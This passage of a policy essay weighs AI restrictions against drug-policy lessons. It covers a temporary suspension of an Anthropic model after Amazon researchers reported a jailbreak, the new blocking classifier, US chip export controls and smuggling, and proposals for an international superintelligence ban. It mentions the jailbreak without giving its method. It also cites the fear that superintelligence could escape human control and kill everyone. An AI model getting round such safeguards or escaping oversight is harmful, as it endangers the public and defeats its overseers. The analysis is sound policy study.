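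Anthropic's comparison is persuasive about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but it is weaker evidence about what they might have obtained by pushing the same method further. In the first days, officials couldn't easily have known whether the jailbreak was a small gap or the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic itself describes the model under Fable 5's safeguards as better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These were reasonable grounds for acting quickly, but less convincing grounds for keeping the controls in place for 18 days if tests showed early on that weaker models could do the same.

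### What the order cost and what it produced

The most concrete result was a new safety classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to the less capable Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That judgment covers the old safeguards too, which raises doubts about whether the suspension was necessary.

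Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier recognises one kind of request but doesn't change the model's abilities, so it does nothing against undiscovered techniques. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made fully jailbreak-proof. To create a "safety margin", it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only those.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but hasn't said how often. Even a small error rate can affect many harmless requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 attacks and also blocks 9,999 harmless requests, or about 100 for every attack. That may be justified if one attack could shut down a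 hospital, but not if the attacker can get the same help from another model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained after Fable 5 came back that it refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about coding.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale that rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first of these. Such a scale could prevent a repeat of June, when there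 was no agreed standard for deciding whether a jailbreak justified government action.

Only part of this is a gain from the order. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and an executive order on 2 June had already set up closer cooperation. The company would probably have blocked a jailbreak that Amazon reported to it anyway. The later order most likely made Anthropic move faster and promise more, but the promises are voluntary. Anthropic wants the rules written into law and applied to its competitors too.

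Nobody has measured what users lost while the models were offline. Opus 4.8 and other companies' models stayed available, so most people could switch to a slightly worse model. If Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws as a jailbroken Fable 5, as Anthropic argues, then defenders could also use it to find them, and the loss was small for simple security work. Organisations using Mythos 5 probably lost more, because they had no equal substitute. They went without it for at least two weeks, and partners outside the United States waited longer. The Amazon report was not about Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a model.

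Some of the harm may last longer than the suspension. A manager at the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world are now wary of depending on models that can disappear from the market. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries have a stronger incentive to build their own frontier models or buy from less restrictive suppliers. Tom's Hardware notes that while Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest score of any accessible model on a test of long office projects. These are predictions and a brief change in rankings, and they don't show that many customers left for good. But a control meant to deny foreigners an advantage would defeat its purpose if it led them to do without American models.

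The order is best compared with a narrower one that gave Anthropic a few days to block the technique while Fable 5 stayed online, and suspended the model only if the company failed or testers found that the jailbreak unlocked something new. Judging by Anthropic's tests, that would have produced the same classifier with little added risk and without cutting off the defenders who were using Mythos 5. Testing before release would have avoided even more of the disruption, because people would not yet have been using the models. The government took roughly that approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which officials previewed before their wider release in July.

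## What controls on AI chips have done

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Four years is long enough for smugglers to organise and for Chinese companies to find substitutes, whereas Italy's ChatGPT ban and the suspension of Fable 5 ended within weeks. The chip controls are therefore the fullest test so far of whether the effects that critics blame on drug bans also appear in AI.

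Developers train AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The controls are meant to keep China's armed forces and intelligence agencies from using such chips and to preserve the American lead in AI.

### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rules covered chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as Nvidia's best chip, the H100, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. When the government restricted the H800 too, Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. The table draws on Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* and *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power.

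| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover the H800 and sales to Chinese companies' overseas branches |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20 |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restrictions, and China then limits H20 imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
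| November 2026 | The US restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 to China |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that allowing its export to China would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The United States approved the exports on the condition that shipments to China not exceed half the number sold to American customers and that an independent US laboratory test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

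By May 2026 the US government had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Far fewer seem to have arrived. In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible. China's government, which wants companies to depend less on American technology, withheld approval for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. For much of 2026, Chinese rules may have held back legal imports of H200s more than American rules did.

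### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought AI chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Half of the estimate follows chips as they leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected allegations from court cases and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for chips that may never have reached China and raised it for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

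chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose that half of the 282,000 reached China. The answer then depends almost entirely on how much smuggling comes to light.

| Share of smuggling detected | H100-equivalents smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,410,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 80% | 176,000 |

These results are close to Epoch AI's for this half of the estimate, which had a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. For that guess, Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

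The other half of the estimate multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese market, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it gives a median of 700,000 chips.

The two methods give roughly the same result, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on some of the same news reports, and the dealer method draws heavily on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A third estimate, of 452,000, also builds on that study.

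Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the known total. In the larger one, prosecutors say that people connected with the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that passed much of it to China, though the indictment specifies only $510 million reaching China. One of Supermicro's co-founders has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In the other, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

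New smuggling cases keep appearing. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California computer company. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of sending restricted servers to China through other countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the paperwork named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where the servers needed no licence. One order of 27 servers with H100 chips cost about $7.6 million. At that price, and with the usual eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips.

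The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024 but are missing from Epoch AI's April 2026 list, so they are an example of the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI tried to allow for. They would add only about 3% to the known total. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that, a month before that arrest, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

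### How the chip trade differs from the drug trade

The drug-policy critics were right that banning something valuable would create a large illegal market. Smuggled chips sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A supply-chain analyst told Gerut that the controls had made chips scarce and that "the money is just too good" for smugglers to resist.

Most of the other harms of the drug trade are absent or much milder in the chip trade. China doesn't ban the sale of these chips, so dealers there have less reason than drug dealers to settle disputes by force. Buyers lose Nvidia's technical support, but that is a nuisance, far less serious than the danger of taking a pill of unknown strength. Enforcement has led to few prosecutions, compared with more than a million drug arrests a year in the United States. Enforcement still costs money, and the administration asked for $450 million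 to fund the export control agency in 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Blackwells reportedly made up about 80% of Nvidia's total output that year, so smuggled chips were less advanced overall than legal ones. Cowan's "Iron Law" would instead lead us to expect smugglers to favour the most powerful chips, since a strong chip is as easy to hide as a weak one.

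Some smuggling attempts also fail. Gerut describes three people who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million through a false customer in Thailand. One of them told another to remove every mention of China from a sales pitch, according to court records. The seller's compliance checks stopped the deal, and a second attempt failed too.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also, apparently legally, rent time on American chips in other countries and use them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The adult-website laws produced the same kind of displacement, though with much less money involved. Smuggling was therefore only one of the ways Chinese companies got around the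 controls, and Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. Companies need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for American-owned buyers.

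Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. He may have wanted to discourage stricter rules, but the remark suggests that rented chips mattered a great deal. It is too early to know whether the rule works or whether the data centres will move again.

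### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run used 2,048 H800 chips and cost $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments and the price of the chips, but was still strikingly low. Many people concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to work more efficiently.

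One part of V3's design supports this. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to meet the export rules. They would have had less reason to reserve those units on unrestricted H100s.

Other savings are harder to credit to the controls. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Google researchers had published work on this approach years earlier, and every developer wants cheaper training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that costs were falling by about four times a year across the industry and that V3 roughly fit that trend. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports chip controls, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but costs were visibly falling well before V3.

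The timing also weakens the claim. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so the first version of the rules did not much limit the raw computing power that DeepSeek could buy. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in later, leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, some of what looked like efficiency came from evading the controls.

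The shortage of chips may well have encouraged some clever engineering. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too. DeepSeek has also repeatedly called a lack of computing power its greatest constraint, which suggests that the shortage did not help it on balance.

### The turn to open-weight models

Chinese companies now release many of the best open-weight models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that American restrictions may have encouraged this. A company that fears losing access to foreign technology has good reason to prefer a model it can run and alter itself.

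Researchers counted how often programmers copied AI language projects on GitHub around four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among users they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American, a difference of about one copy per project every eight weeks.

The study inferred each user's country from the time of day. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time, so any copy made before 6 p.m. London time in winter counted as Chinese. That includes most of the European working day and the morning in New York. One of the four decisions was mainly a subsidy for American chip factories. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the last decision, which could have raised interest by itself.

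Jin and colleagues also found that China pulled ahead in the number of papers on efficient AI after the 2022 controls. However, they compared numbers of papers, not the share of each country's research that was about efficiency. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so this gap could have widened even if Chinese researchers had no special interest in efficiency.

Open-weight models might well have spread in China without the chip controls. China's government endorsed open-source software in its five-year plan of 2021, before the controls began. Companies that are behind also often give their models away to attract users and outside improvements. Meta did this with its Llama models in the United States, where it faced no export controls. Jin and colleagues report only an association, and their evidence is consistent with the controls modestly encouraging something that Chinese companies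 already had reasons to do.

### Chinese chips

A ban on American chips also gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia and its supporters have long warned that the controls would help create a strong competitor.

Huawei has so far remained far behind Nvidia. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire compared the two companies by multiplying the number of chips each makes by the processing power of each chip. He calculated that even if Huawei produced twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, its total for 2025 would be about 5% of Nvidia's. He expected that figure to fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing power than its best existing chip, the Ascend 910C.

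These forecasts are based on company plans, and Huawei's actual output in 2026 could differ. A comparison with Nvidia also doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused, since China was already behind in chipmaking before 2022.

The evidence on equipment is more convincing. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and McGuire argues that this has left them with a manufacturing process Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Huawei got around this in 2023 and 2024 by having TSMC make nearly three million of the silicon pieces for its Ascend chips, in violation of the controls. Huawei's use of TSMC despite the controls suggests that Chinese factories could not easily do the same work.

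The United States restricted both AI chips and the equipment for making a substitute. This helps explain why substitution has been weaker with chips than it was among OxyContin users, who could easily switch to heroin.

### How much the controls reduced China's computing power

A large illegal trade can exist alongside an even larger reduction in supply. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20 chips before the April 2025 restriction and got the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Epoch AI's list of cases implies a price of about $25,000 for an H100, so the same money could have bought about 720,000 H100s, assuming Nvidia could have supplied that many. By this rough calculation, the limit on chip quality reduced the computing power China got from its legal purchases alone by the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, about three-quarters of the median estimate for smuggling.

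The total effect is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that China had about 1.9 million, including smuggled chips. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If China had acquired a fifth of the world's AI computing power, it would have had 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its actual total. But American companies have greatly increased their spending since 2022, and Chinese companies might not have kept up even without controls. If China's share had been only 10%, it would have had 2.2 million, and the controls would have reduced its total by about 300,000.

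The difference between 2.5 million and 300,000 matters more than the exact amount of smuggling. Settling it would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without US sales restrictions, which nobody can observe.

The quality of Chinese models is another possible measure. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI separately estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023.

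Supporters of the controls can rightly point out that China is still behind, and critics can rightly reply that a lag of months is small for a country with so much less computing power. Neither fact shows how far behind China would have been without the controls. Chip controls also don't stop Chinese developers from learning from American research, or from training on American models' answers, as American companies accuse some of them of doing. Test scores don't measure how many people a company can serve, which depends partly on its supply of chips.

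The November 2026 rule could provide better evidence, because some Chinese developers relied heavily on chips rented abroad and others did not. If the heavy renters fall behind the others over the next year or two, that would suggest that access to American chips makes a large difference. Comparing states showed the effects of the change to OxyContin in a similar way.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

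Britain tried similar controls during the Industrial Revolution. It banned the export of textile machinery and forbade skilled workers to emigrate, to protect its lead in making cloth. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States with the designs in his memory and helped set up a successful spinning mill in Rhode Island. Others smuggled out machines and parts. Parliament allowed skilled workers to leave in 1824 and ended the ban on machinery in 1843, by which time manufacturers in Belgium and elsewhere were building their own.

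When Britain banned exports of textile machinery, its machine makers complained that they were losing customers and that the ban encouraged foreign competitors. Nvidia makes a similar argument about Huawei. The chip controls have a better chance of lasting, because making an H100 takes a factory full of equipment that only a few companies supply, whereas a good mechanic could build a spinning machine from memory. Britain kept its lead in textiles for decades, but historians can't easily tell how much the machinery ban contributed.

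### A lead over a rival

Drug laws and the Montreal Protocol are meant to prevent harm directly, by keeping people away from a dangerous product, whereas the chip controls are meant to keep one country ahead of another. If the controls deprived China of the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips, they were effective by that standard, but that alone does not show that they reduced harm.

Some argue that less computing power leaves China's government with weaker weapons and less capable surveillance, but nobody has measured that effect. The controls also keep chips from Chinese hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses, and the benefits they lose count even if American officials give them no weight. If the controls encouraged the release of open-weight models, they also made it easier for people everywhere to run capable AI without safeguards.

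A secure lead could also let American developers spend more time on safety, while Chinese developers trying to catch up might spend less. A seven-month lead gives American companies at most seven months for extra testing, and only if they don't use the time to race each other.

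## Whether a ban on advanced AI would create dangers of its own

American officials designed the chip controls to slow one country down, but some campaigners want to stop every country from building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at practically all mental tasks. They fear such a system could escape human control and kill everyone. Opponents reply that a ban would create new dangers, and several of their arguments resemble criticisms of drug laws.

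### What the proponents want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a short call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists widely agreed that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported doing so, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, which counted more than 50,000 signatures. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. The organisers' announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The call's wording is broad enough to unite such people partly because it leaves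 out who would enforce the ban and how.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also signed. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to ban it everywhere. He argues that no government has an interest in a technology nobody can control. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. AI scientists cannot offer a similar calculation for superintelligence.

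The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations.

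Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take about two years to reach the upper limit. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory.

Better methods can make up for fewer chips, so the treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Countries that stayed out would face export controls and sanctions. If a forbidden project went ahead, members could take further steps to disrupt it. Scher and colleagues compare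 these steps with past interventions over arms control, which have included bombing nuclear sites. People could keep using existing models and building specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but the halt could last for decades.

The idea of such a treaty dates back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The campaign's best-known book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that the book makes a far less developed case for a treaty, or for having one now, than for the danger. Most objections to a ban concern the case for a treaty or its timing.

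### Development that moves elsewhere

If a ban binds only some developers, the others can continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Browne's first step, a British ban on superintelligence work, has the same weakness. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move that work to California. A British ban would therefore matter mainly as a way to persuade other governments.

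A ban that displaces AI development could also leave the world worse off than no ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause could drive the work underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to armies, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses.

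The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. The secret Soviet programme that violated it employed about 60,000 people, so a government can hide a workforce as large as the one MIRI wants to monitor. An AI project is harder to hide in some ways, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. But smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China even while American officials were looking for them.

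If a ban shifts development to less careful developers, the harm depends on how much a developer's care matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a ban there is a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence in the next 20 years. If careful companies build it, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so the overall risk is 9%. Under a ban, only secret or reckless developers would try, and the chance of catastrophe if they succeeded would be 30%. The ban would reduce the overall risk only if it cut the chance that anyone builds superintelligence in that period from 90% to below 30%.

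MIRI's researchers would dispute that careful companies are much safer. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence's goals reliably match what people want. If they are right, it matters little who builds one, and a ban helps if it delays everyone. People who trust the leading companies more have better reason to worry that a ban would shift development to less careful developers.

Critics also expect limits on chips to push developers towards methods that need fewer of them, much as Cowan expected drug enforcement to favour stronger drugs. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The computing needed for a model at the treaty's upper limit would fall below the lower limit, under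 which nobody checks, in just over four years. Progress can also come in leaps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by about as much as two years of usual progress.

A ban could speed this progress up or slow it down. Developers with few chips have more reason to use them efficiently, but they also have fewer for experiments. DeepSeek found ways around the limits on its chips, but it has called the lack of computing power its greatest constraint. Scher and colleagues accept that home computers could eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving, and this is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as chips.

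Knowledge is hard to restrict, however. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that opponents of American encryption controls printed the code for RSA on T-shirts. But spreading a known algorithm is easier than discovering a new one, and discovering better ways to train AI usually takes many experiments. Those experiments need chips, so a limit on chips would help enforce a limit on research, at least at first.

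### A jump when the pause ends

If factories kept making chips during a pause, developers would have many more of them when it ended. This stockpile of unused computing power is called the compute overhang. Suppose every year the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples and better methods make each unit three times as useful. Without a pause, the largest run becomes 12 times as effective each year. The table shows how much growth would be available at once after a three-year pause.

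| What continues during the pause | Growth available when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 1,728-fold |
| Chips only | 64-fold |
| Methods only | 27-fold |
| Neither | None |

Even in the first row, developers get no further than they would have without the pause. The danger is that they get there in one step instead of three, so nobody can learn from problems with the models in between. The example probably exaggerates the jump, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large training runs, though they would still want some to run existing models.

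MIRI's treaty would hold back methods but not chip production, so it is closest to the second row. Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit on training gradually, but this requires the pause to end by agreement, because nobody could enforce small steps if it collapsed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty could move quickly with the chips it already had. Dismantling the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but it would also take away current AI services. They chose the milder version partly because governments are more likely to accept it.

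Activity surged after some earlier pauses ended. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 but kept designing them. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as any before it. Nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, up from 116 in 1958. Similarly, the US government froze licences for new television stations from 1948 to 1952, and the number of stations more than tripled in the two years after the freeze ended.

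Battleships made no similar leap after a 1922 treaty largely stopped the main naval powers from building them until the mid-1930s. Japan's *Yamato*, launched in 1940, carried 18-inch guns, but British and Japanese designers had planned ships with guns of that size before the treaty. During the pause, navies spent more on other ships, and the United States and Japan converted some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers.

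In 1974, biologists suspended some experiments that combined genes from different species. They resumed them under safety rules the next year, after a conference in Asilomar, California. Genetic engineering then advanced quickly but with no obvious jump, perhaps because the pause was too short for much to accumulate.

These few cases fit the idea that a jump depends on what people keep building or designing during the pause. We can learn less from them about how dangerous a jump in AI would be, since none of these technologies could help improve itself.

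### Chips, uranium and concentrated power

Critics of controls on AI chips say that enforcing them could require more surveillance of users than controls on uranium, which supporters often cite as a comparison. Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor enrichment plants and reactors without monitoring the people who use the electricity. The same AI chips can serve a hospital, a film studio or a weapons laboratory, so inspectors may have to examine what customers are doing to detect forbidden uses. Critics fear that a government with this power could use it against its opponents. Rulers who controlled the supply of such an important technology might also be very hard to remove, especially in countries where democracy is already weakening.

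MIRI's plan supports part of this argument. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips, intelligence agencies would search for hidden ones, and officials would track researchers. The council in charge would start with two members, the United States and China, and China is already an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues hope that devices built into the chips will eventually show whether the chips are training a new model or only running an existing one, which would reduce the need for inspections. Nobody has yet shown that such a device could resist tampering and keep customers' work private.

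At first, the monitoring would cover data centres and not ordinary computers. Phones, laptops and a small company's server with eight H100s would all fall below the limit of 16 H100s. But if AI methods kept improving at the current rate, the limit would have to fall to about a fifteenth of one H100 within five years to give the same protection, and a good gaming computer can reach that level. The treaty's research ban is meant to prevent this and so keep ordinary computers free of monitoring, but it would put thousands of scientists under surveillance.

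Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer for people who think such a system is close. Those who doubt it will compare the treaty with life now and see a large increase in state power for an uncertain benefit.

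Nuclear controls are a somewhat reassuring precedent, because Britain and France have kept them without becoming police states. But those controls affected relatively few people, and the ones MIRI proposes would affect a much larger industry.

Enforcement could also start a war. Governments have already used suspected weapons programmes to justify invading Iraq and bombing Iran. If intelligence agencies suspected a secret training run in a country with nuclear weapons, an attack on the data centre could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI's plan relies on the two strongest powers wanting the ban enough to avoid that situation. A mistaken accusation between them would be the hardest case for the plan to handle.

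### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that superintelligence, if it goes well, could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so many people alive today would die because of a long delay. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will die without the operation.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that success would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence at once then raises life expectancy if

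(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *ln* is the natural logarithm. The present death rate, *m*, is 1/40 a year, and the death rate after success, *n*, is 1/1,400 a year. When the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is not to wait. The table shows some results.

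| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years |
| 20% | No delay | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

When safety research makes little progress, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, unless the risk is very high. A delay of a few years is enough if progress is fast. The results depend heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. With that assumption and a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, but it would be nearly 11 years if success added only 20 years of life.

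Bostrom favours moving quickly until developers have a system that could match people at most tasks, and then pausing for some months or a few years before they release it widely. Researchers could learn more from a pause at that point because they could test the real system. MIRI wants to stop earlier, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. A late pause also requires the leading company or country to use up its lead by waiting, when its rivals may be only months behind.

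His calculation counts only the length and quality of the lives of people who exist now. On the forum LessWrong, several critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. One said that not minding extinction so long as the present generation does well was like the view of a sociopath. Others pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the system.

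Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this view as a complete ethics, and that working out what one moral view implies is a normal exercise in philosophy. He also noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. They do, but this doesn't show that citizens would accept a large risk of extinction for a chance of longer life. Bostrom himself found in 2003 that very long delays can be justified if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. The moral assumption therefore matters at least as much as the estimates of risk.

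Critics also asked why Bostrom gave so little weight to other ways of extending life. He agrees that progress in medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. MIRI's treaty would keep existing models in use and allow specialised systems, so some of AI's medical benefits could arrive during the ban.

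If a ban on advanced AI delayed new cures, the people harmed would be as hard to identify as those harmed by a slow drug regulator. The harm would also be harder to demonstrate, because a regulator's critics can often cite a medicine that already works in another country, while nobody can yet name a cure that only superintelligence could have found.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think a ban would target the wrong danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will probably spread slowly and remain under human control, as earlier technologies did. They are more worried about what people will do with it. They advise rejecting non-proliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, and investing in resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something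 goes wrong.

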